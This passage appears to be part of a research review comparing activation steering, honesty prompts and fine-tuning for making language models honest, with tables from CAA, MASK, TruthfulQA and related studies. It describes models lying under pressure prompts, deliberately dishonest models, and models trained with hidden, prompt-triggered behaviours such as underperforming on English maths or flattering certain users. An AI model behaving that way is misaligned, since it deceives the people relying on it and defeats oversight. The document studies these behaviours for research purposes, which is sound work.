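Panickssery and colleagues tested the combination directly by running Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 questions with two lettered answers, one of which accepted something made up. One example of the format is a question about whether the Marauder's Map, an object from the Harry Potter books, helped bring the United States into the First World War. In one system prompt, they told the model that it was very accurate and believed things only on evidence, and in another, that it hallucinated a lot. The scores are the average probability of the hallucinated answer, so lower is better.

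| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Against hallucination | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| For hallucination | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

Subtracting the vector lowers the probability by 12 points without a system prompt and by 5 points with the instruction against hallucination. The instruction lowers the probability by 7 points in the unsteered model and doesn't change it in the steered one. If the two reductions had been additive, the probability with both would have been 0.35 instead of 0.42. The reduction in the log-odds of the average also shrinks with the instruction, from 0.48 to 0.20, so the result is the same whether measured in percentages or log-odds.

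A floor effect might still be responsible. An average of 0.42 could come from 21 questions on which the model is nearly certain of the wrong answer and 29 on which it is nearly certain of the right one. Neither steering nor an instruction could improve the answers to those 29. The sample is also small. The interaction of 7 points amounts to three or four questions, the table gives no standard errors, and rounding alone could change the interaction by up to 2 points.

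The 13B model was also not ideal for this test, because its unsteered score is close to the 0.50 expected by chance and steering improved it only modestly. In Llama 2 7B Chat, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.39. An instruction might have reduced that larger gain by more or by less, but the table with system prompts covers only the 13B model.

Steering toward hallucination gives the opposite result. Adding the vector raises the probability by 24 points without a system prompt and by 35 points with the prompt that asks for hallucination. Alone, that prompt slightly lowers the probability, from 0.54 to 0.52, but it adds 9 points once the vector is present. This is synergy in both percentage points and log-odds, where steering's effect grows from 1.1 to 1.8. One plausible explanation is that Meta had trained this model to be safe and helpful, so an instruction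 to make things up has little effect until steering weakens that training. An instruction to be accurate doesn't conflict with the training, but it also adds little to what the model was already trained to do.

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that, for most behaviours, CAA can change a model beyond what prompting achieves. The hallucination scores support this, because steering moves them in the intended direction under every prompt. Their description of CAA's effect as "additive" is harder to defend, because adding the instruction to a steered model does not reduce hallucination further, although adding steering to an instructed model does. A developer who has already written the instruction should expect an improvement of about 5 points from the vector rather than 12.

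The effects on sycophancy are much smaller. The system prompt against sycophancy, "You think for yourself and are always truthful", is the closest of the set to an honesty instruction. It lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.55. If the two effects had added perfectly, the result would have been 0.53, and rounding could explain the difference. Adding the vector, which should have increased sycophancy, also lowered the probability to 0.60. These effects are small and inconsistent, so they are poor evidence about interaction in either direction.

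The same experiment covered five other behaviours, and not all of them followed the pattern seen for hallucination. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals by 22 points without a system prompt and by 33 points with a prompt telling the model never to refuse. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the reduction grew from 12 points to 21. System prompts and CAA vectors can therefore reinforce each other, and the substitution seen for hallucination may not extend even to other measures of honesty.

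### Two interventions on MASK

CAA's hallucination test gives the model no reason to lie. Ren and colleagues designed MASK to supply one. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The evaluation has three steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which honesty conflicts with some other goal. For example, a system prompt may state a fact privately and encourage the model to give users a different story.
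2. In separate conversations, ask about the same proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two more questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, record that the model has no belief. When the pressure prompt itself supplies the fact, skip this step.
3. Have another language model convert every reply into a value for the proposition, then use ordinary code to compare the statement made under pressure with the belief.

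A contradiction counts as a lie. The honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies, so evasions and cases with no clear belief count the same as honest statements. This matters for the two models on which Ren and colleagues tried interventions. Without intervention, Llama 2 7B Chat lied in 21.5% of cases and was openly honest in only 27.5%. In the remaining half, it evaded the question or had no clear belief. An intervention could raise the honesty score by turning lies into evasions, without producing more honest statements.

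The first intervention was a system prompt asking for honest and truthful responses. Ren and colleagues placed it before each test's existing system prompt and labelled it as coming from the developer. The second was LoRRA, trained on the contrast between honest and dishonest prompts.

| Model | Lies without intervention | Gain from the honesty prompt | Gain from LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.5% | 12.2 points | 6.6 points |
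| Llama 2 13B Chat | 24.7% | 8.8 points | 13.1 points |

The instruction worked better than LoRRA in the smaller model but worse in the larger one. If the reported improvements are in percentage points, the better method removed over half of the lies in each model. Two models are too few to tell whether size caused the reversal. Ren and colleagues also used one plain wording for the prompt, and a better wording might have changed the ranking.

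The MASK paper reports separate scores for the honesty prompt and LoRRA, but none for the two combined. If the gains were additive, using both would leave each model lying in fewer than 3% of cases, which seems optimistic. LoRRA trains a model to behave as if an honesty prompt had shifted its activations, so adding a real honesty prompt may help less. The combination could still help, because MASK prompts contain pressure to lie that neither intervention fully overcame alone. Testing both models with the two interventions together would settle the question.

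### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most later studies also test steering and prompting separately. Bas and Novak compared them on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rating how strongly each response showed the target trait. Their "misalignment" group includes deception, hallucination and sycophancy, and they tried to increase these traits, not reduce them. Steering scored 71.3 out of 100 on this group and prompting 69.4. Despite the similar overall scores, steering beat prompting by more than 60 points on hallucination. It also did better on sycophancy and power seeking, but worse on psychopathy.

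The result for hallucination agrees with CAA's table, where a prompt asking for hallucination had no effect and the vector had a large one. Neither result shows that steering is the better way to make a model honest. Steering also made the text much less coherent. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and the steered replies often drifted away from the question. A steered model could therefore score highly for hallucination partly because it was producing nonsense.

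*AntiPaSTO* (2026) includes an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Think is asked whether to tell a white lie to a boss after arriving late from a night of partying. A prompt meant to make the model less honest lowered its score from 1.125 to 0.375, the opposite of the intended direction. This is a single scenario, and it too compares prompting alone with steering alone.

Prompting often increases honesty at least as well as steering vectors do. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of ways to elicit honesty from a range of deliberately dishonest models. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, simple fine-tuning and prompting outperformed probes and steering vectors, but no method was a real success. Turner and Kurzeja's steering vector also failed to beat prompting on the second version of Gemini 1.5.

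### Steering against a dishonest prompt

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* attributes such disappointing results largely to poor training data and a poor choice of layer. In their own experiments, the researchers instead applied steering under a system prompt that tells the model to be dishonest. Each scenario gives the model a job and a mistake it has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. An affected user then asks what happened. The honest and dishonest versions of the system prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers built the steering vector from 50 such scenarios and tested it on 112 others.

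Under the dishonest instruction, steering Llama-3.3-70B at its best settings brought the average honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method. In a separate test with five-turn conversations, the steered model under the dishonest instruction closely matched the unsteered model under the honest one, so steering can undo most of the effect of a dishonest instruction.

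The main experiment tests the dishonest prompt with and without steering, but it tests the honest prompt only without steering. The interaction between prompt and steering therefore can't be calculated.

Two of the methods give some reason to expect that missing effect to be small. They measure how far each token's activation lies along the honesty direction, which is its projection ρ, and compare it with a boundary m that separates honest from dishonest responses. The simpler of the two uses this rule:

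- If ρ is below m, move the activation along the direction until its projection reaches a chosen honest value.
- If ρ is at or above m, leave the activation alone.

When an honesty instruction already puts most tokens above m, this method changes little. The instruction then substitutes for the method by design, which is sensible because it avoids disturbing a model that doesn't need correcting. But m is an imperfect boundary. In Llama, tokens from ordinary test questions often fell near or below it, so the method damaged the model's general abilities.

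The same honesty vector also helped when models had a reason to lie other than a direct order. In a version of the game Among Us, where hidden impostors try to deceive the rest of the crew, steering only the impostors raised the crew's win rate from 49% to as much as 95%. On MASK, the vector reduced the proportion of lies by about 60%. Góral and colleagues spread the steering over many layers, which improved honesty on MASK in six of seven open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) compared with both no steering and single-layer steering.

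These gains could well be larger than an honesty prompt would achieve, but there is no comparison to confirm this. Ren and colleagues' honesty prompt removed between a third and over half of the lies in two much older models, so the effect of a well-chosen prompt on Llama-3.3-70B is still unclear.

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, came closer to a full crossing, though their purpose was to help language-model judges spot subtle manipulation by showing them a more honest alternative to each reply. They trained a vector on a single example to make the honest reply more probable, even under a prompt that provokes a dishonest one. They then used it to steer Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, under both the ordinary and the provoking prompts.

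This produced all four kinds of reply for 520 questions. The judges rated both steered and unsteered replies for manipulation, but Eshuijs and colleagues used only the ratings of the unsteered ones. To compare all four kinds, they measured text similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. The replies to the two prompts had an average similarity of 0.979 without steering and 0.988 with it, so steering reduced the provoking prompt's effect on the text. Steering also changed the provoked replies more than the ordinary ones. Similarity to the unsteered version was 0.979 for the provoked replies and 0.987 for the ordinary ones.

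One would expect this if steering had the most effect where the prompt had made the model dishonest. But the differences are tiny, and texts can be similar without being equally honest. A vector that made every reply blander would also make the two sets more similar.

The steered replies did help the judges. In a related test on feedback about poems, a judge that saw one reply at a time gave the more flattering reply a higher sycophancy score in 42% of cases. With a steered alternative for comparison, it did so in 77%. The test measures how well the judge detects sycophancy, not how honest the steered model is.

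### A weak prompt or a hostile one

One possible reading of this evidence is that steering makes up for a weak prompt. In CAA's hallucination test, the instruction adds nothing once the model is steered. Many honesty vectors are derived from the same contrast that an honesty instruction draws, and in several comparisons prompting does at least as well as steering. If so, when researchers test steering without an honesty instruction, part of the benefit they measure is one that an instruction would also have provided. A developer could get much of that benefit by adding a sentence to the prompt, without needing access to the model's activations or risking incoherent text.

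Steering may matter where the honesty instruction is missing, ignored or contradicted. A developer doesn't always control the whole prompt, since a customer may add a system prompt and a user may ask the model to lie. Some dishonesty also comes from training rather than the prompt. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to as much as 79.4%. The researchers had built the steering vector from the original model, so the original honesty direction still worked after fine-tuning.

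The two readings are compatible. If steering and an honest instruction do much the same thing, steering should help most where that instruction is absent or has failed. But in CAA's table, subtracting the vector gained only 5 points under the prompt that instructed the model to hallucinate, compared with 12 under no prompt. That prompt hadn't increased hallucination, so steering had no added hallucination to remove. A contrary instruction gives steering more to correct only if the model obeys it.

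There is stronger evidence that steering defends against dishonest prompts than that it adds much to a good honesty instruction. Several tests found large gains under dishonest prompts in a capable model, while the evidence that steering adds to an honesty instruction comes mainly from 50 multiple-choice questions given to a model from 2023. A large gain under a dishonest prompt also doesn't show how much a developer would gain in ordinary use, because much of it is honesty that the prompt had removed and steering restored.

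## Answer formats used to build and to test an intervention

Researchers run the model on one set of prompts to build a steering vector and on another to measure its effect. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), both sets usually consist of questions with two lettered answers. A vector could do well on such a test by changing which letter the model chooses, but have little effect on the sentences the model writes.

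Suppose a vector built from lettered questions gains 20 points on other lettered questions but only 5 on written answers. Lettered questions may be easier to shift with any vector. Alternatively, this vector may benefit from the match between the prompts used to build it and those used to test it. A second vector, built from written answers, would help to tell these explanations apart, as in these invented scores:

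| Vector built from | Gain on lettered questions | Gain on written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered questions | 20 | 5 |
| Written answers, if lettered questions are easier to shift | 20 | 5 |
| Written answers, if the match matters | 8 | 12 |

Comparing scores within a column is safer than comparing them along a row, because a test of letters and a rating of written answers use different scales. The 20 points overstate what the first vector does for written answers, whether or not it matters that the formats used to build and test the vector match. Building the vector differently would recover some of the loss only if the match matters.

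### Changed instructions around the same questions

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) kept the lettered questions and changed the instructions around them. They used CAA on 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The datasets include TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test, but most of the others concern opinions, personality traits and attitudes to matters such as being shut down. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset, tested it on 50%, and used the other 10% to choose settings.

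For each test question they computed the logit difference:

m = logit(letter of the answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other letter)

If only these two letters count, m is the log-odds that the model picks the behaviour. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average m over the test questions at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A steerability of 1 means that each unit of strength adds 1 to the average log-odds. A negative steerability means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, so raising the strength lowers the average log-odds.

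Tan and colleagues' basic prompt has a system message telling the model to be helpful, honest and concise, so it already includes a mild honesty instruction. The changed prompts use an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour being tested. This instruction either replaces the system message or appears at the start of the user's question. For TruthfulQA, the two instructions are "You always respond truthfully" and "You always respond untruthfully". In some tests, Tan and colleagues built a vector under the basic prompt and applied it where the user's question encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In others, they built the vector under a system message that encouraged the behaviour and applied it where the user's question discouraged it, or the reverse.

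Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts were usually easy to steer under the changed ones. The rank correlation between the two steerabilities was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A rank correlation measures only whether the order of the datasets stays the same, so it would still be 1 if the changed prompts halved every steerability. On average, steerability was lower under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and some datasets were far from the general pattern. The correlations also pool all 40 datasets, so they are weak evidence about truthfulness in particular.

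Tan and colleagues define a second measure, relative steerability, that isolates the effect of the match. If v_A and v_B are vectors built under prompts A and B, and s(v, B) is the steerability that v achieves when tested under B, then

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Both steerabilities come from the same test, so the comparison is within a column. A value of 0.6 means that the vector built under the other prompt has 60% of the steerability of a vector built under the test prompt. Tan and colleagues gave all versions of a vector the same length so that none could look better just by being longer.

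Relative steerability tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two prompts, though the correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This could be a problem for honesty research, because a developer might build an honesty vector under neutral prompts but need it most under prompts that push the model to lie, where the unsteered model behaves very differently. The vector that countered dishonest system prompts in Llama-3.3-70B had an advantage in the main test because the researchers had built it from the same kind of scenario. But it also helped on MASK and in Among Us, so its benefit wasn't limited to matching prompts.

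### Bias towards a letter

The average slope also hides large differences between questions. On several datasets, steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions. Tan and colleagues traced part of this variation to whether the behaviour was option A or option B. The model was easier to steer with the behaviour as option B on a dataset about accepting changes to its goals, and as option A on one about self-awareness. They found a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others.

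This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters, so that each stood for the behaviour about half the time. Balancing the data removes one kind of letter bias. Suppose the activations for A differ from those for B by t because of the letters themselves, and choosing the behaviour adds b. CAA subtracts the activations for the other answer from those for the behaviour, which gives b + t when the behaviour is A and b − t when it is B. Over a balanced set, t cancels out and the average is b.

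They cancel only if t is the same in both halves of the data. If the letter part averages t_A when A is the behaviour and t_B when B is, the vector becomes

v = b + (t_A − t_B)/2

which still contains a push toward one letter. Even a vector with no such remainder has to pass through the later layers, and these may turn it into a stronger preference for one letter than for the other. Tan and colleagues did not determine which of these mechanisms, if either, produced the bias.

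A balanced test set then hides the problem. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of the behaviour and, separately, 1.5 to the log-odds of A. Then m rises by 2.5 when A matches the behaviour and falls by 0.5 when B does. The average gain of 1 looks like a success, even though m falls on half the questions.

Correcting the model's scores for its general preference for one letter, a common remedy for ordinary position bias, does not help either. The correction subtracts the same amount from the steered and unsteered scores, so the difference between them stays the same. To reveal the bias, a researcher has to report the steering effect separately for questions where answer A shows the behaviour and questions where answer B does.

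### Seven ways of building a vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the prompts used to build the vector and kept the test the same. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the datasets from the same collection of model-written questions, with 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. Each building prompt contained a lettered question and at least one of three further parts:

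- a prefilled answer, meaning that the prompt ends with the letter already chosen
- an instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it
- five demonstrations that show the behaviour or its opposite

These parts can be combined in seven ways. When the prompt included a prefilled answer, the researchers recorded activations at the chosen letter, as CAA normally does. Otherwise, they recorded them at the end of the prompt, just before the model would answer, and relied on the instruction or demonstrations to create the contrast.

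All seven kinds of vector raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly better than the rest. All were also unreliable, because steering moved 29% to 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt. That share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. Adding demonstrations or an instruction while building the vector therefore doesn't seem to be an easy way to make it reliable.

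Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts often pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain this, because repeated draws of 200 or more examples under one kind of prompt gave similarities above 0.99. Braun and colleagues suggest that the model needs different activations when it is about to choose a letter than when it has just read one.

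Two vectors at nearly right angles can perform equally well on the same test. To first order, adding v changes the logit difference by g · v, where g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activations, so the test measures only how far each vector extends along g. A test with another format has another gradient, so two vectors that tied on lettered questions could have very different effects on it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the work, states that every vector was tested in one standard format, so this experiment can't reveal such differences. All seven prompts used to build the vectors also contained lettered options, so even the least conventional vector was built from a format that had a good deal in common with the test's.

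Some evidence from written reasoning suggests that the test setting matters more than the source of the vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its reasoning, a cue that researchers put in the prompt. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on the GPQA science questions. Vectors built from any of the datasets worked there, including some that had no effect on the dataset they came from. This fits the explanation that steering shifts results more easily on some tests than on others, and gives little support to the idea that a vector works best on the kind of prompt it was built from. The datasets differ mainly in their questions, though, and changing the answer format from letters to sentences may matter more.

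### From letters to written answers

Tan and colleagues regard written answers as what ultimately matters, but chose multiple-choice questions with lettered options because success is easier to measure objectively. To support this choice, they cite earlier findings that the two formats generally agree, and that when a reply begins with a letter, the rest usually matches that option. The second finding covers only replies that begin with a letter, so it doesn't show what happens when the prompt offers no letters.

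Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example in which two answer formats gave different results. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility under a system prompt telling the model never to let users change it, then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. Given two lettered options, the steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change". Without the options, the same question, with the same vector at the same strength, produced a reply that the model could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

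The corrigibility example uses one question and one sampled answer per format, so it shows that the formats can disagree but not how often they do. A single sample can also hide an intervention's effect, as another example from Pres and colleagues shows. They steered the model toward short-sightedness, told it that it was farsighted, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. In the sampled answer, the model chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But just before the word that stated the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and the short-sighted words together had more than half of the total. Without steering, none of the ten most probable words was short-sighted. The steering had a large effect that the sampled answer didn't show, and the same could be true of the corrigibility example.

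Pres and colleagues measured the likelihood of prewritten answers instead of sampling answers from the model. For each of 50 open questions, GPT-4 wrote one answer that matched the target behaviour and one that opposed it. The researchers placed these answers in chat-style prompts and measured the probability the model assigned to each, with and without the intervention. They rescaled the log-likelihoods so that behaviours could be compared. They focused on the least likely matching answers and the most likely opposing answers because these had the most room for improvement.

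The table gives the rise for matching answers and the fall for opposing ones, so positive numbers are improvements. The percentages refer to the hardest 25%, 50% or 75% of answers.

| Intervention | Rise, 25% | Rise, 50% | Rise, 75% | Fall, 25% | Fall, 50% | Fall, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| CAA, against hallucination | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
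| CAA, toward hallucination | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CAA, toward corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| CAA, toward short-sightedness | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CAA, toward sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Inference-time intervention (ITI) is the only method that clearly makes desired answers more likely and undesired answers less likely. CAA against hallucination mostly makes false answers less likely, without making true ones much more likely. The short-sightedness vector makes both desired and undesired answers less likely, so a test that measured only the undesired ones would overrate it.

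All of these shifts look small beside the result for lettered questions in the same model, where subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the made-up answer from 0.81 to 0.39. However, the rescaled shifts can't be converted into percentage points, and the unsteered model already preferred most of the true answers, which left less to gain. The test also only approximates free writing, because the model rates text by GPT-4 that it might never produce itself.

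ITI may do better here because it was built from answers closer in format to the test. Li and colleagues found its directions from complete written answers, whereas CAA's vectors come from single letters. But the two methods also differ in where they intervene and in their training questions, so the comparison can't confirm that format is the reason. A fairer comparison would build each method's vectors from both written answers and single letters. Building a CAA-style vector from written answers is difficult because, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes, a written answer has no single token that stands for the whole choice.

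Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested a change of questions separately from a change of format. He built CAA vectors for four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two-choice questions. He set the steering strength under a limit on how much it could harm performance on three general tests, then kept it fixed. He first applied the hallucination vector to 150 TruthfulQA questions with one true and one false answer. Subtracting the vector raised the average probability of the true answer by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen2.5 the probability fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Overall, the vector carried over quite well to new questions in the same format.

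Then he had the models write answers to 24 open prompts for each of three behaviours. A language-model judge that didn't know which answers came from steered models rated how strongly each showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4. These are the averages over the four models:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
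| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering against sycophancy worked in both formats. Steering against hallucination made three of the four models more truthful on TruthfulQA pairs, but it did not reduce hallucination in written answers and may have slightly increased it. The lack of benefit matters more than the possible increase, because a difference of 0.2 points isn't strong evidence of harm when each condition had at most 96 answers and nobody had checked the judge against human raters.

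Turner and Kurzeja found a similar mismatch in the second version of Gemini 1.5, where a vector raised the score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by 17.6 points but made free-form answers slightly worse. The sycophancy result suggests that this doesn't always happen. A change of task can even make steering stronger. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors for some writing styles lost much of their effect on summaries and emails, compared with the setting used to build them, but a vector for tweet-like style had a stronger effect.

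Written answers also expose failures that a test with two lettered options would miss, because it would still record a valid choice. Raj discarded 12 of 288 sets of answers because each contained at least one answer that did not finish within the 4,096-token limit. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 under steering, and five involved the hallucination vector.

### What the answer options give away

A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer among the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish between producing a correct answer and separating it from incorrect ones, which can be much easier. On competition mathematics problems, they found that agreement between multiple-choice scores and actual correctness was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements,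 the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. An intervention could therefore make a model better at recognising true answers without making it write more of them.

The answer options alone can also reveal the correct answer. TurnTrout described a decision tree for the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA that picks the odd one out and eliminates options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be correct. For example, "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" rule each other out as the meaning of a song. Both tricks failed on only 37 of the 256 questions analyzed. A working version of the tree, which used Gemini to compare the options, got about two thirds of the questions right, somewhat below the tree's theoretical accuracy.

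These tricks work only when all the options are visible together, so they don't affect the original MC1 scoring. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, many reference answers are paraphrases of each other because the benchmark's makers wanted people and automated judges to have good coverage when checking written answers. For the revised version, they chose by hand one false answer per question that expressed the misconception the question targets and, where possible, resembled the true answer in length and format.

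The similar scores on both versions are some evidence that past results for unmodified models are valid, although similar scores would also be expected if both versions shared the same shortcut. They are weaker evidence about interventions, because a vector or fine-tuning run that uses TruthfulQA questions could teach the model shortcuts it hadn't been using.

There is good evidence that the revised version still has a shortcut. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on half of the items, showing it only the two answer options. It then picked the true answer for 83% of the other half, again without seeing the questions. They note that a model may not use such a shortcut when it can read the question. A classifier of this size could also use factual knowledge, since an answer such as "nothing happens if you swallow gum" can be checked without the question.

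*Judging by the cover* avoids that ambiguity by using a classifier with no factual knowledge. Its inputs are six properties of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and how varied its vocabulary is. After training on part of the revised TruthfulQA, the classifier labelled individual answers from the rest as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. It scored a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one about 71% of the time, which is roughly how often it would pick the true answer if given one of each.

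Most of the signal comes from negation. Removing the count of negations lowers accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowers it by less than one point. The truthful response to a misconception is often "no", so this isn't simply a mistake in the benchmark. But an intervention that only makes a model more inclined to say "no" would raise its score under both MC1 scoring and the revised version.

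The same paper tests whether classifiers built from TruthfulQA learn this style. The researchers fed TruthfulQA answers to nine language and text-embedding models, and trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations to tell true answers from false ones. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so that the false answer was longer and contained the negations and hedging. The classifier that used Llama-3.2-3B was right on only 26.7% of the reversed pairs, well below chance. When the researchers trained it instead on 476 TruthfulQA pairs, chosen so that the six features barely helped to tell true from false, its accuracy was 45.0%. Accuracy on the reversed pairs rose significantly for five of the nine models. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, the choice of training set did not significantly affect accuracy for any of the nine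 models.

ITI also selects attention heads with linear probes trained on true and false TruthfulQA answers. Each probe uses a single head rather than a whole representation, so the result may not carry over exactly. But it is good reason to suspect that part of ITI's "truthful direction" is a direction for denial and caution, which would fit the sample answers in which steering made LLaMA reply that nothing happens. Running the steered model on the reversed pairs would test this. Steering should help there too if the direction represents truth, but should make the model choose more false answers if it represents style.

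Other datasets used in honesty research have similar problems. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a model that prefers short answers will appear to detect hallucinations. TurnTrout found that the shorter answer is correct in 65% of the questions that Panickssery and colleagues used to build their hallucination vector. A vector built from those questions could partly represent length. If so, part of its gain on test questions from the same set would come from favoring the shorter answer, which is usually right there too. That part of the gain would disappear on open questions, where the model has no second answer to compare.

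## Fine-tuning and the prompt

A steering vector can pick up accidental features of the prompts used to build it, such as a preference for one letter. Fine-tuning can do the same with its training prompts, and its effect also varies more directly with the evaluation prompt. LoRA shows why. Its correction adds BAx to what a layer computes from its input x. In the simplest case, rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the added term is

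BAx = (a · x) b

This is a steering vector b whose strength, a · x, depends on what the model is reading. If x is the sum of a part t from the template and a part q from the question, the strength is a · t + a · q. When every training example has the same template, t is always present, so nothing in the training data favors a correction that works without it. As an invented example, suppose a · t is 1.5, a · q is 0.5, and each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds of a truthful answer. Training then raises the log-odds by 2 under the training template, but by only 0.5 under a template that contributes nothing along a.

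The same term can change how the model responds to instructions. If an honesty instruction adds i to the input, the strength changes by a · i, which may be positive or negative. Training can therefore make the instruction more or less effective, even if no training example contained an honesty instruction. Ordinary steering adds the same vector with or without the instruction, so the two interact only when later layers process the sum. Full fine-tuning replaces BA with an unrestricted matrix, whose output depends on x in the same way.

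Training can also make a model behave without a prompt as it would with one. Cooney and colleagues used this method to build models with hidden behaviours. They described each behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had GPT-5.5 make minor edits. Then they removed the system prompt and trained the model on the edited answers. A model trained this way on an honesty instruction should gain little from being given the instruction again, because it already behaves as if the instruction were there.

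Some of these behaviours depend on the prompt by design. One model does badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language. Another gives uncritical praise only when the user appears to be a researcher at Anthropic. The training data included borderline cases that showed the model when not to display the behaviour. Honesty training without such cases doesn't show the model how far the new behaviour should extend.

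### Training on letters, testing on sentences

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice questions they had used to build their CAA vectors. For each of seven behaviours, they trained one copy to choose the answer that showed the behaviour and another to choose the other answer. They tested every copy on 50 new multiple-choice questions and 50 open-ended ones, with the vector subtracted, absent or added. GPT-4 rated how strongly the open-ended answers showed the behaviour. The paper's main text gives the scale as 1 to 10, but the rating instructions in the appendix use 0 to 10, which fits the several reported averages of 0.00.

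For hallucination, the results were as follows. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Lettered, no steering | Lettered, vector subtracted | Written, no steering | Written, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.39 | 3.28 | 2.60 |
| Against hallucination | 0.32 | 0.31 | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Toward hallucination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.12 | 4.14 |

Training against hallucination worked on lettered questions, and subtracting the vector afterward had little further effect. Subtraction lowered the probability of the made-up answer by 42 points before training and by 1 point after it. Gemini 1.5 showed a similar overlap between a vector and LoRA. Here, the trained copy answered 35 of the 50 test questions correctly (70%). If it put nearly all the probability on its chosen letter every time, right or wrong, the average probability of the made-up answer would be about 0.30, close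 to the 0.32 in the table. The remaining errors were therefore probably confident ones that a vector of this strength couldn't reverse.

On written answers, the same training raised the hallucination score from 3.28 to 3.96. Subtracting the vector lowered the score by 0.68 without training and by 0.94 after it. This difference of 0.26 is only weak evidence of synergy, because over 50 answers it amounts to 13 rating points, which two answers could account for. The increase after training is also uncertain. It amounts to 34 rating points, or about four answers changing from accurate to almost wholly made up, and the paper gives no standard errors. Still, there is no sign that the training helped. Steering the untrained model gave the lowest score, 2.60, while steering the trained model gave 3.02.

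The copy trained toward hallucination did even worse, at 5.12. The direction of training mattered in the expected way, but both copies hallucinated more than the original model. Perhaps any training on these letters damages written answers. If so, training itself added about 1.3 points, and its direction raised or lowered the score by about 0.6. A third copy, trained on questions answered by letter but unrelated to hallucination, would test this.

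Training against other behaviours also had different effects in the two formats:

| Behaviour trained against | Lettered, before | Lettered, after | Written, before | Written, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.00 | 4.62 | 4.34 |
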